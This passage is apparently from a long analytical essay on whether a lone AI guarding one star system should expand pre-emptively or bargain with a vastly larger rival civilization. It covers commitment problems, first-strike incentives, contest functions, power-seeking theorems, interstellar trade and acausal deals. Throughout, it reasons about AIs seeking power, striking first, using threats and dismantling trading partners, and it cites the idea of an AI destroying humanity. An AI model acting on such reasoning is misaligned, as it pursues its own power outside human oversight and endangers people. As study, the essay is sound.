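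The figure of 3.9 depends on B making all the offers, as the side growing stronger does in Powell's model in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. If A could instead hold out for the best terms B would accept later, B would keep the 6.9 it could expect from a later war. Peace would then be worth 4.1 to A, but A would still attack.

More generally, Powell shows that war follows if the amount one side can expect from fighting rises from one period to the next by more than peace would save. In the example, peace saves 0.2, while B's expectation from war rises by 1.5, from 5.4 to 6.9. A slower change could avoid war. If A's chance fell only to 45% in the first period, B would have just enough to offer A to keep the peace. If it went on falling by five percentage points a period until it reached 30%, and each period was otherwise like the first, B could prevent war by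 giving A between 85% and 100% of the benefits in each of those periods.

A's local goal makes it harder to appease, because present benefits are worthless to A unless they protect the structure later. B would have to offer things that last, such as territory, sensors or weapons. But B's promise would be much easier to keep. B would be giving up one star system, and would have a reason to break the promise only if that system was worth more than the resources needed to take it.

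A party that stops growing may want to strike while it still can. This is an argument against A choosing local defence and waiting while B becomes stronger. But if B can verify that A is holding back, B has no reason to fear what A might become. If A will never expand, B loses nothing by waiting, since its own position only improves. The American officers who proposed an early war with the Soviet Union, by contrast, were worried about an opponent whose arsenal was growing.

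How much A's temptation matters depends on when they meet. If B is already millions of times as large as A, A's chance of winning a general war is close to zero, so waiting would hardly lower it. An early strike would then make sense only as a local operation, for example against the first B settlements near A's home. The danger would be greatest if they met while they were roughly equal and B was growing quickly.

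Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities to prevent war between humans and AIs. A and B could similarly limit the industry that B builds within range of A. Powell notes that the weaker side can also slow the shift in power by putting more resources into weapons, though A has few to divert. An ally could help more. In a study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, Fearon and Laitin found that changes in foreign support often came before the end of the fighting. A third civilization close enough to act could strengthen B's promise by agreeing to help A if B broke it.

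The theory's best statistical support comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control try to lock in their policies. Powell thinks this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak, and A and B would share no institutions.

Powell also describes a reason for war that requires no change in power. Being ready to repel an attack uses resources every year, so a state may fight one war to remove the threat rather than maintain its defences forever. An AI that wants to guard a structure until the end of time would have to maintain defences for a very long time. However, A would choose war for this reason only if it had a realistic chance of eliminating B.

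### First strikes and small concessions

An advantage to striking first can wreck a deal even if neither side is growing. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot dies and cannot punish the other.

Suppose war costs each side the usual 0.1, and A would win 55% of the time if it struck first but only 25% if B did. A needs a share of more than 0.45 to resist attacking, while B will concede no more than 0.35. Both would still prefer some division to war, but neither could trust the other to respect it. A deal can hold only if the difference between A's two chances of winning is smaller than the combined cost of war, and here the difference is 0.30 and the combined cost is 0.20.

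Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks it more often narrows the range of possible deals and makes other problems worse. A strong defence widens that range, so if Millidge is right about space warfare, A and B should find it easier to trust each other when they are millions of light years apart than when they are at neighbouring stars.

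Some concessions also change the balance of power. If A lets B settle a star inside its buffer zone, B gains a site for lasers and can use it to demand the next star. According to Powell, Fearon found that such concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance only slightly, because the side under pressure keeps giving way. A could avoid war this way and still lose its whole zone, one star at a time, because no single star would be worth fighting for.

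War becomes possible when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, greatly raises the other side's chance of winning. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of all the benefits, the increase has to be at least d/(1 − d), or about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of the benefits. A might avoid being worn down by treating the edge of the zone like such a pass and preparing in advance to fight for the first star inside it. B would have to know this before its settlers set out.

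### Racing to commit

Commitments can solve these problems, but the wish to make them can create another. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent does not care whether somebody deliberately forced a bad choice on it, so it will give in to a bully whenever giving in is better than fighting.

Suppose A expects 0.3 of a region from war and B expects 0.5. If B first commits irrevocably to giving A no more than 0.31, A does best to accept. If A first commits irrevocably to refusing anything below 0.49, B does best to accept. Each side therefore wants to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully or knows who the other is. If both make these commitments, they go to war, although both would have preferred any agreement giving A between 0.3 and 0.5.

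Light lag makes the race to commit first worse. If A and B start a billion light years apart, each can bind itself and its probes long before it could hear of the other's commitment. As with rival claims to a galaxy, they might disagree about which commitment came first, so a rule that the later party must yield might not settle the dispute. They may not even need to communicate to start racing, since each could predict from theory that rivals exist and commit itself against all of them.

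Kokotajlo wrote at the top of *The Commitment Races problem* that its claims were strong, but vaguely stated and weakly held. The main objection is that a sophisticated agent would refuse to reward this behaviour. If B expects A to reject 0.31 and fight, committing to that offer gains B nothing. An agent that resists is no longer one of Kokotajlo's pure consequentialists, and enough agents that resist would discourage bullying. But A and B would also need similar ideas of what counts as bullying. If A thinks its fair share is 0.45 and B thinks A's fair share is 0.35, each may fight to punish the other's greed.

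A can reduce this risk by asking for very little. A commitment to defend one system and a modest zone around it is compatible with almost anything B might want, unless B has already made a commitment that allows no exceptions, for example by building probes that must use every star they reach.

One proposed protocol would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Each party would then decide whether to make its commitment final, and could base that decision on what the others had done. The parties would have to accept the protocol before they start racing, which is difficult for civilizations that have not met.

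Another approach is to make failure less destructive. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* concerns changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Roughly, the agents reduce the damage from conflict but commit to bargaining as if the damage were the same. For example, A and B could agree that if their talks failed, they would hold a lottery with the same odds as the war instead of fighting it. If they then bargained less carefully because failure would do less harm, they might fail more often and lose the benefit. So they must also promise to make the same offers as before. They would not have to agree on what was fair, but they would still need a way to make the promise binding. As with drawing lots for A's home, A would gain less from this than B.

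### Can B's centre bind its frontier?

All of this treats B as a single party, although the ships that reach A may have left B's home hundreds of millions of years earlier. If B's frontier moves at 90% of light speed and is 100 million light years from home, a new order from the centre will take a billion years to catch up with it, ignoring cosmic expansion. By then the frontier will be a billion light years out. The centre therefore cannot negotiate with A on behalf of its frontier, and can only rely on instructions it gave the colonists before they left.

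Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, raises the problem of whether they would still follow those instructions. In his economic model, colonists send out "seeds" that settle new stars, grow and launch more seeds. Colonists differ in their values or can change them, and each colony chooses its own strategy. Hanson thinks property rights would be very hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of light speed, so the model assumes that whoever reaches an empty star first gets it.

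Under these conditions, selection determines who is at the front, whatever the founders wanted. Suppose each colony there launched enough seeds for ten to survive. A colony that launched sooner, with resources for fewer seeds, might have only two survivors, but they would get ahead of everyone else, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until an average of one seed per colony survives, at which point nobody can go faster without dying out. If honouring an old treaty slowed colonists down, those who ignored it would take the lead.

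This suggests that A may have little reason to trust a promise from B's founders by the time B's ships arrive. A local agreement might not last either, since other colonies could refuse to recognize it.

Selection for speed may also protect A for a while. Hanson's seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring stars, so the front passes over many systems without stopping. Fighting for a defended star would slow the leaders down. The greater danger would come from those behind them, who find fewer empty stars and try to settle more kinds of places. But Hanson expects few colonists to remain far behind the front, and expects those few to hurry to catch up. In the model's steady state, some stars are never settled. Hanson ignores differences in how hard stars are to defend and does not model a collision between two civilizations, so his model is only weak evidence of how B's colonists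 would treat A.

The argument depends on variation among colonies. If B is an AI that copies its goals perfectly and gives its colonies no freedom to change them, selection cannot act and the founders' instructions will survive. Copying would have to be extremely reliable. A frontier that advanced 1,000 light years at a time would need a million generations to cover a billion light years. With one harmful error per ten million copies, about 10% of lines of descent would contain an error by the end, and one faster line could be enough to change the frontier. An AI could probably make errors much rarer by comparing many copies. It could also program its colonies to attack any that stopped obeying, although they would have trouble catching a faster one.

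A cannot know in advance which kind of B it will meet. If B's goals are stable, its founders could protect A by programming every probe to leave small, peaceful civilizations alone, and A could check for this instruction by examining the first probes to arrive. If B's colonists have evolved to race, A will have to deal with each group that comes within reach, and its best protection will be to make its star harder to take than others nearby.

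## Does bargaining power depend on the resources already held?

How much B will concede in a deal depends on how it expects a war to go, and so on how strong the two sides are. Strength comes from matter and energy, which come from territory. On this view, bargaining gives A another reason to expand pre-emptively rather than an alternative to doing so, because A will get better terms if it already holds a lot of territory when the two meet.

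Proposals for cooperation between AIs often assume that bargaining power depends on the resources already held. In the merger described in LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, for example, each side's weight reflects its strength. There is also some evidence from an experiment by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in which people with unequal fighting strength bargained under the threat of conflict. The deals reflected the difference in strength. Greater inequality also made conflict more likely when players chose their own demands, but not when they responded to a mediator's proposal. A and B would probably have no mediator, so a weak A might get worse terms and also run a greater risk of getting no deal.

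### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash published the standard formal account of bargaining in 1950. It says nothing about offers and counter-offers. It starts from the disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if there is no deal, and selects a single outcome. Ray and Vohra (2024) describe the rule as using the product of the payoffs "net of disagreement points". Suppose A expects u from a war over a region worth 1, and B expects v. If a deal gives A a share x, Nash's solution is the x that maximizes

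(x − u) × (1 − x − v).

The two factors always add up to the same total, so their product is largest when they are equal. Both sides then gain the same amount compared with war:

x = u + (1 − u − v)/2.

In the earlier example, where A expected 0.3 from war and B expected 0.5, the shares are 0.4 and 0.6. In terms of A's chance of winning, p, and the two sides' losses from war, a and b, the formula becomes

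x = p + (b − a)/2.

Each percentage point increase in A's chance of winning therefore adds a full point to its share, while each point increase in B's losses adds half a point. A also benefits from caring little about its own losses. If a were zero, A's share would rise from 0.4 to 0.45.

Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, considers a war that destroys part of the prize. If a fraction φ survives, Nash's solution gives A

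x = φp + (1 − φ)/2.

If war would destroy a fifth of the region, A would get a tenth of it even with no chance of winning, because B would give up some of the region to avoid the damage. But A could do that much damage only if its weapons could reach a fifth of the region, so this share also depends on A's strength.

All of this assumes that A wants as much as it can get. If its goal is local, more territory is worth nothing to it once its home is safe, so B cannot increase the product of their gains by conceding more. As long as B would lose much more from a war than from leaving A its home, Nash's solution gives A its home and B everything else, whether A's chance of winning a war is 40% or 0.04%. A's strength then matters only because it determines how much B would lose in a war. If A also needs a buffer zone to be safe, its chance of surviving a war matters again, because A would get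 a wider zone if it expected more from fighting.

### From territory to the odds of winning

A contest function turns the resources of two sides into their chances of winning a fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, review the versions that economists use. One of them, which allows for a defender's advantage, can be written as

p = dR^m / (dR^m + S^m).

Here p is A's chance of winning, R is A's resources and S is B's. The higher the exponent m, the less luck matters and the more likely the side with more resources is to win. The factor d is A's advantage as the defender. If both sides have equal resources, A wins with probability d/(d + 1), so d = 1 means no advantage and d = 100 means a 99% chance of winning.

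Suppose A holds one star system and B holds 1,000. With m = 1 and d = 1, A has about a 0.001 chance of winning. If resources are less decisive (m = 0.5) and d is still 1, A's chance rises to 0.03. With m = 1 and a defender's advantage of d = 100, A's chance is 0.09, and with d = 1,000 it is 0.5.

If A expands while B still holds 1,000 systems, the same formula with m = 1 gives A these chances:

| Systems A holds | No defender's advantage (d = 1) | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
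|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

More territory always helps A, but how much depends on the defender's advantage. With d = 100, A's first nine extra systems raise its chance of winning by 41 percentage points, and the last 900 in the table raise it by eight. With no defender's advantage, A needs as many systems as B to get even odds.

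If m is large, a modest expansion achieves almost nothing for a side that is far behind. With m = 10 and no defender's advantage, A would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of winning with 100 systems against B's 1,000. But going from 10% fewer systems than B to 10% more would raise A's chance from 26% to 72%. The case for expansion is therefore strongest if the two sides are nearly equal and resources are decisive.

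These numbers illustrate the argument but do not predict anything. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no study that had estimated a contest function from real conflicts. Even the general form is uncertain. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that a formula based on the ratio of forces suits a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information. Where there are refuges and information is poor, Hirshleifer preferred one based on the difference between the forces:

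p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(S − R))).

This version is much worse for A when the gap in forces is large, although it sounds better because even a side with no forces has some chance of keeping something, and space has plenty of refuges. With k = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, a gap of 999 units would give A a chance of about four in a billion billion.

### Making one star cost more than it is worth

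The table also assumes that B uses everything it has against A, and B has no reason to do that for one star. A does not need to match B. It only needs to make its place cost more to take than it is worth to B. If the place is worth V to B, and B must spend k units for every unit that A spends on defence, then A needs to spend more than

V/k.

Suppose V is one star system and k is 20. A must then use just over 5% of its own system. B's size does not appear in the formula. If B had 100 billion systems, it could easily take the star, but it would still lose more than it gained.

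The contest function leads to the same threshold. Take m = 1, and let R and S now be only the resources that each side commits to this one fight. B's expected gain is

V × S/(dR + S) − S.

The first small amount that B commits brings in V/(dR) for each unit spent, and every later unit brings in less. If dR is at least V, no attack of any size pays. With V = 1 and d = 20, that again means defences worth 0.05 of a system. Below the threshold, A's protection weakens gradually. If B chooses the most profitable attack, A keeps its home with probability

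√(dR/V).

With defences worth only 1% of its system, A would still have a 45% chance, however much B owned elsewhere.

The threshold depends on m. A needs defences worth about 5% of its system when m = 1, and about 11% when m = 2. With m = 0.5, no defence deters B completely, because a very small attack always has a worthwhile chance of success. If A devoted 5% of its system to defence, B would do best to send a force worth about 1%, and A would survive with a probability of 98%. After 30 such attacks, A's chance of having survived them all would be about even. An AI that wants its structure to last indefinitely would therefore need to find out the value of m.

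A also has more reason than B to fight for this place. In one of Hirshleifer's examples using the difference formula, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units, the second does best to commit nothing, and the first gets 93% of the prize. Hirshleifer remarks that the side that values the prize more does disproportionately well because it also fights harder. A would be in that position, since the structure is all it cares about and B could use almost any other star.

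### When B would pay more

The threshold assumes that V is small, which is false if B wants to eliminate a possible rival. Suppose B holds 100 billion systems and thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that A would someday take or destroy them all. Removing that risk is worth 100 systems to B, in addition to the one it would capture. With k still at 20, A would need defences worth about five systems. B's size matters here because a larger B has more to lose. Expansion would be a poor remedy if it frightened B further. If holding five systems made A seem ten times as dangerous, A would need defences worth about 50.

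B's technology might also improve as it grows, which would reduce k. Suppose k is 20 when B has 1,000 systems and halves every time B's territory increases tenfold. Once B held 100 million systems, k would be about 0.6, and A would need defences worth 1.6 systems. Millidge avoids this problem by assuming that neither side has any technology left to invent, but even then only a civilization with very many stars could build the intergalactic laser.

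The reply also fails if A's advantage is small. If k is 1, A must use its entire system for defence, and if k is less than 1, it needs more than it has. For a structure that cannot move, k could be far below 1. If B had already built an intergalactic laser, A would need more than a million stars' worth of shielding to make B use up one star burning through it.

Gathering a million stars would be a very inefficient way to solve this problem. Territory may help A more by keeping B's lasers at a distance than by supplying weapons. In the contest function, a buffer zone would increase d rather than R. This is a reason to occupy such a zone, but not to claim thousands of galaxies.

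### The paradox of power

A poor side can also do better than its holdings suggest. In economics, *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) argues that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of what they own into the conflict. Hirshleifer uses the idea to explain why political systems redistribute income from rich to poor.

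In a model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, two sides each divide their resources between producing goods and making weapons, then contest everything they have produced. Suppose one side starts with 60 units and the other with 40, with m = 1 and no defender's advantage. Each does best to put 25 units into weapons, which is 42% of the richer side's resources and 63% of the poorer side's. They then have equal chances of winning the remaining 50 units, so each can expect 25 and the richer side loses its initial advantage.

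The richer side limits how many weapons it builds, because each one reduces the goods it hopes to win. The poorer side has less to lose from building weapons, since most of those goods come from its opponent. The less productive side also ends up better armed, because it gives up fewer goods for each weapon. A resembles an extremely unproductive side, because it has no other use for its matter and so gives up nothing it wants by making weapons.

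This complete equality requires the two sides to have fairly similar resources. With m = 1, the poorer side must have more than a third of what the richer side has. If A had one unit and B had 1,000, A would put everything into weapons, and B would do best to put in about 31 units, or 3% of its resources. A's chance of winning would then be about 3%. That is 30 times higher than in the calculation where both sides use everything they have, but an AI with one structure to protect would still very probably lose it.

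Hirshleifer adds that the richer side gains relatively if the decisiveness of conflict, m, is high enough. With one unit against B's 1,000, A's chance of winning would fall to 0.6% at m = 2, and B's relative advantage would grow if m were above about 4.6. The model also includes B's entire output in the prize, although A could probably never capture it. The paradox suggests that A would have to face less force than B's holdings imply, but it doesn't show that A could safely remain at a thousandth of B's size.

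### Why the bargaining rule matters

A peaceful settlement avoids the destruction of war but can still require a great deal of arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider two sides that build weapons and then negotiate, when no one can enforce a limit on weapons. If both sides know that they will divide the goods according to their odds of winning a war, each builds exactly as many weapons as it would to fight one. With m = 1, they use half of their resources for weapons.

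Pre-emptive expansion could work the same way. If A claims a galaxy to get better terms, its gain depends on how strength affects the final deal.

Skaperdas examines a set of rules that combine an equal split with a split according to the odds. If γ is the weight on the odds, A's share is

γp + (1 − γ)/2.

Suppose two equally placed sides are competing for a prize worth 100, and m = 1. If γ is 1, each spends 25 on weapons and receives 50, leaving it with 25. If γ is 0.5, each spends 12.5 and is left with 37.5. If γ is zero, weapons don't affect the deal, and each keeps the full 50. Under Nash's solution, γ equals φ, the fraction of the prize that would survive a war, so the more destructive a war would be, the less each side can increase its share by arming.

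Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, compare three rules for sides that use disputed land and their own labour to produce goods:

- Split-the-surplus gives both sides the same gain over what they expect from war.
- Equal sacrifice makes both sides give up the same amount from the best deal that each could hope for, which is the one that leaves its opponent no better off than war.
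- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes each side's gain over war proportional to the largest gain it could hope for.

When the two sides are identical, they arm most under split-the-surplus and least under equal sacrifice, with Kalai–Smorodinsky in between. They divide the land equally in every case, so both are best off under equal sacrifice. Under split-the-surplus, a side that builds another weapon gets the whole benefit of a stronger threat but shares the loss of output with the other side. Under equal sacrifice, another weapon helps its owner only indirectly, by reducing what the opponent could hope for, and it reduces what the owner could hope for too.

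Anbarci and colleagues use this to defend governments' seemingly hypocritical practice of condemning threats while continuing to arm. If these condemnations help maintain a norm against rewarding threats, they can reduce everyone's spending on weapons. The paper's proofs do not cover Nash's solution, but in simulations that solution behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky. A later analysis, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, finds that Nash's solution always leads to some arming. Under equal sacrifice or split-the-surplus, the two sides can have no weapons if they gain enough from trade.

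A norm like this would weaken the argument for expansion, but a powerful B might not accept it. In numerical examples with unequal sides, Anbarci and colleagues found that very large differences could leave no rule that was best for both, and A and B are extremely unequal. B will also reject any deal that gives it less than war would. If A has a 0.001 chance of winning and war would destroy a tenth of the region, B expects about 0.9 of the region from war, so no rule can give A more than about a tenth. For a local goal, though, this limit matters less than whether B thinks a war is worth fighting.

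### Taking the reward out of threats

Some bargaining rules reward a side for being able to hurt the other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of a series of online posts on bargaining, discusses rules based on an imaginary contest in which each side maximizes its own payoff minus its opponent's. Suppose B can do something that would raise its own payoff by 10 and lower A's by 100, and the two sides can make payments to each other. This would put B ahead by 110, and under such a rule A would pay half of that, 55, to stop it. If B found a way to make the same action lower A's payoff by 1,000, A would have to pay 505, so both sides would have a strong reason to invent more harmful weapons.

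The ROSE value, introduced later in the same series, reduces this reward. Roughly, it averages what each side would get over the different orders in which they could take the initiative. In the example, A would pay B only the 10 that B would have gained by carrying out the action, however much the action would have hurt A. There is also a theorem that giving every player a button that only destroys other players' payoffs does not change the result.

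If A and B both followed this rule, A could not improve its terms by aiming projectiles at B's systems or by developing vacuum decay as a weapon. B could not demand a thousand systems for sparing the structure. It could ask only for what it would gain by taking the star, which would be nothing if A's defences were above the threshold. Strength would still matter, because if B could take the star using few resources, it would gain by doing so and A would have to compensate it.

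The proposed ROSE value has known gaps. It does not fully deal with conditional threats, in which B says it will do harm unless A takes a particular action, because these are mathematically hard to distinguish from offers of a reward. Some games also have more than one ROSE solution, so the players would still have to bargain over which to use. Finally, B is free to reject the rule, and it has the least reason to adopt it if it is much stronger than everyone it expects to meet.

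### Is more power always better?

The argument for expansion relies on the idea that more power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025) examines this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defining power as the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result may be a set of probabilities rather than a certainty. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick it. If that option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly pick it and may accept some risk to get it.

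Real choices usually involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that, in such choices, no general ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. The proof uses an example that works with three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one of its choice, and the other three each have a one-in-three chance. The second option lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, and the other three each have a one-in-six chance.

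Which option gives an agent more power depends on its goal. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally should take the first option, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it a five-in-six chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second option, which raises its chance of success from a third to a half. A is like the agent that hates one outcome, since every future in which the structure survives is equally good to it. A needs the power to prevent the structure's destruction, and holding a thousand galaxies may not provide that better than a well-defended home.

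Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and for anything close to it. Almost every agent would find this attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or pursuing it meant giving up too much. If A arose so early that it could take everything within reach before any rival appeared, the general argument for expansion would fully apply to it. The argument is weaker if A expects to meet others that it cannot dominate, or if its prospects are already good without expansion. For example, if local defence already gave the structure a 99.9% chance of surviving, absolute power could add at most 0.1 percentage points.

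Tarsney leaves open how far one agent's power must come at the expense of another's. In a group of friends ordering a pizza, each could have complete power over the toppings if all the others would go along with any suggestion. When agents want different things and will not give way, one can be sure of getting its outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. A's power conflicts with B's only over B's ability to destroy one structure.

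## What could the parties trade, at contact or before it?

Trade could give B a reason to leave A alone even if B could destroy it, because a cooperative A might supply something that B could not get by conquest. They could exchange goods or information after contact. Some writers think superintelligences could also make deals before contact, without sending each other signals.

### Interest on a long journey

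In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (written in 1978, published in 2010), the economist Paul Krugman asks how merchants should calculate interest on goods that travel at nearly the speed of light. The paper is partly a joke, but its economics is sound.

A trading voyage is a very long investment. If the journey takes N years each way and the annual interest rate is r, the goods that the merchant brings home must be worth at least

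(1 + r)^(2N)

times the original outlay. Otherwise the merchant would have done better to stay at home and buy a bond. Even if transport were free, relative prices on the two planets would therefore differ by this factor. At 3% interest, it is 1.8 for planets 10 years apart and about 370 for planets 100 years apart.

Fast travel complicates the calculation because less time passes on the ship than at home. A merchant who flies to a planet 100 light years away and back at 99% of light speed is gone for 202 years but ages only 28 and a half. Krugman shows that the calculation should use time on the planets. At 3% interest, a bond at home would have grown about 390-fold during the trip. Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008) points out that a traveller could leave a penny in a savings account, take a very fast flight and come back a billionaire. At 3%, that would take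 about 860 years at home. An AI could skip the wait more easily by switching itself off, and would earn the same interest.

Whether A and B could trade over great distances therefore depends on r. At 3% a year, the value of goods would have to grow by a factor with more than 64,000 digits to justify a 5-million-year round trip to Andromeda. But no civilization can grow by 3% a year for that long. One that expands at a steady speed occupies a volume proportional to the cube of its age, so when it is a billion years old, that volume grows by only about 1.5% in 5 million years. If interest rates fell to match, the wait would add about 1.5% to the price.

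Krugman also assumes that investors can forecast prices perfectly and that debtors pay. A and B would have no court to enforce a debt, and they would find promises about trade as hard to check as promises about borders.

### What is worth sending

Neither side would ship raw materials at high speed. Accelerating a kilogram of hydrogen to half the speed of light takes over 20 times as much energy as the hydrogen would release by fusing into helium. Messages use far less energy and arrive sooner.

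Technology might be worth little to B if, as Millidge assumes, mature civilizations have nothing left to invent. A's historical records could still be valuable, because B could not work out from physics how life began in A's system, who built A, or what A had seen of other civilizations. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could use these records to help predict which civilizations it would meet next.

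Information is hard to trade, though, because B cannot judge its worth before reading it and has no need to give anything in return afterwards. A could send its records in instalments, each in return for a further period of peace, but B would have no reason to keep the peace after the last one. Records can also outlast the people they describe. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay about humans and AI, its author accepts that an AI might destroy humanity, keep copies of people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. A would do better to offer something it had to keep producing, such as warnings from its sensors, provided that B couldn't put its own sensors there.

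A could also promise to use matter in ways B wants. If B wants paperclips and doesn't mind where they are, A could turn its spare planets into paperclips without shipping any of them. If A's goal is local, it has plenty of matter free for this. But B could take the planets and make the paperclips itself.

Suppose A's system is worth 1 to B. A pays B a share t of it and puts a share s into defences, and B must spend k units to overcome each unit of defence. By attacking, B would gain the remaining 1 − t but spend k × s, so it does better to accept the payment if

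k × s > 1 − t.

If k is 20, paying half of the system reduces the defences A needs from 5% of it to 2.5%. If k is 1 or less, no payment is enough, because A cannot put more into defence than the 1 − t it has left. Trade can rescue a defenceless A only if A supplies something that B would lose by attacking. If that is worth g to B, the condition becomes

k × s + g > 1 − t.

### Comparative advantage

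According to the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Hall applies this to AI in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*. In Hall's example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. You then give Joe 12 widgets for all the doohickeys. Alone, you would have needed eight and a half hours to make what you end up with, and Joe would have needed 12 hours to make the 12 widgets. Hall concludes that AIs will still gain by trading with humans, even if the AIs become much more productive.

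This compares trading with Joe to ignoring him, but leaves out robbing him. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos. The post suggests that the AI might therefore attack even with a one-in-50,000 chance of success. If a failed attack would end the trade, then on the post's figures the AI would be risking 10 joules to gain 10,000. It would attack only if its chance of success was above one in a thousand, which still gives the person very little protection.

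Hall recognizes part of the problem, which is that AIs may differ in ability much more than humans do, and an early lead in gathering resources could remove the pressure to cooperate. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* describes when this might happen. A single AI of human ability would do better to work as an accountant and buy hardware with its salary than to try to improve itself. It would have reason to stop trading only when it could grow as fast alone as it could with the computer industry's help. B would have passed that point long before it met A.

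B could also replace A. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a sufficiently capable AI will take its trading partner apart once it can rearrange the atoms into a better partner, or into a machine that works without payment. B could probably use its own machinery to do anything that A does with its star. A could then offer only what B cannot reproduce, such as records that A would destroy if B attacked.

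### A model of taking and trading

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine arguments like Hall's. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, a single agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up or produce resources. Each region's final state earns the agent a score, and the agent picks the plan with the highest total.

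The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects the agent's score. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that may need resources to start, but returns all of them at every step and at some point produces new ones. Suppose a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to would supply the resources for a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best plan then takes resources from that region. The same is true if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than any difference the region could make to its score.

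They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a string of zeros and ones. The agent wants ones, and wants them more in some regions than in others. It can burn a digit, which destroys the digit and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all the digits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to. In a region it values, it leaves at most one zero and burns the digits it does not keep as ones. Inhabitants who wanted some other pattern would lose it in both kinds of region.

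Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent will trade only as long as it gains more by trading than it could by force or other means. Richer regions elsewhere do not protect the inhabitants, because the agent can take from those as well. B might therefore want A's star even if it already had 100 billion others.

But the model contains only one agent. Inhabitants can appear in it only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions there. They could destroy ships the agent sent, but they could not strike its property in another region, so the model rules out retaliation. An attack that lost ships would not count as a cheap lunch, because it would not return everything the agent had put in. The theorems therefore show that B would take an undefended star if its resources were useful, but not whether B would attack a defended one.

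The model also applies to A, which cares only about its home region. As in Bostrom's argument, A will take resources from elsewhere if they make the structure safer, but if nothing could make the structure safer, staying at home can be as good as expanding.

### Deals without a message

B's ships may have set out long before A could negotiate with anyone, carrying instructions that B's centre can no longer change. A would therefore benefit most from a deal that B made before launching them. Acausal trade is a proposed way to make such a deal without any contact. Each party predicts how the other reasons and acts on that prediction.

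An essay on the blog Slate Star Codex explains the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. The two players are in separate rooms and cannot talk, but each has a computer with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can work out which deal the other would accept and whether the other would keep it, so they can cooperate without any information passing between the rooms. A player who planned to cheat at the last moment would gain nothing, because the other would have predicted it.

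The essay extends this to superintelligences in different universes, where one wants to protect all sentient beings and the other wants paperclips. The paperclip maker could spare a young civilization in its own universe, and in return the protector could turn an uninhabited star in its universe into paperclips. Each would be offering matter the other could never seize, which avoids the main weakness of A's offer to B. But the trade works only if each cares about what happens in a place it will never see.

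### A surrender agreed in advance

*The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, imagines how a weak AI might use such reasoning. A new superintelligence wakes near the centre of a galaxy more than two billion years ago. The universe is already 12.8 billion years old, so the newcomer is almost certainly not the first superintelligence. An older one would have different goals and far more resources, and would destroy the newcomer. The newcomer couldn't win, but over thousands of years it could build weapons terrible enough to gain some concessions when it surrendered.

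It then sees no reason to wait. It simulates the older AI it fears most and starts to negotiate with the simulation, threatening to ruin everything the older AI values within one parsec (about 3.3 light years). The simulated Older Brother replies that it is frightened too. When it first woke, it could not know it was the oldest, so it also spent its first milliseconds negotiating a surrender.

Older Brother asks the newcomer to imagine two AIs, A and B, 1,000 light years apart, neither of which knows whether the other is stronger. Each promises that if it turns out to be the stronger one, it will protect the other's values as long as this is not too inconvenient. Some pairs might merge their goals, while in others the stronger AI would leave the weaker one alone in its own star system, which is what A wants.

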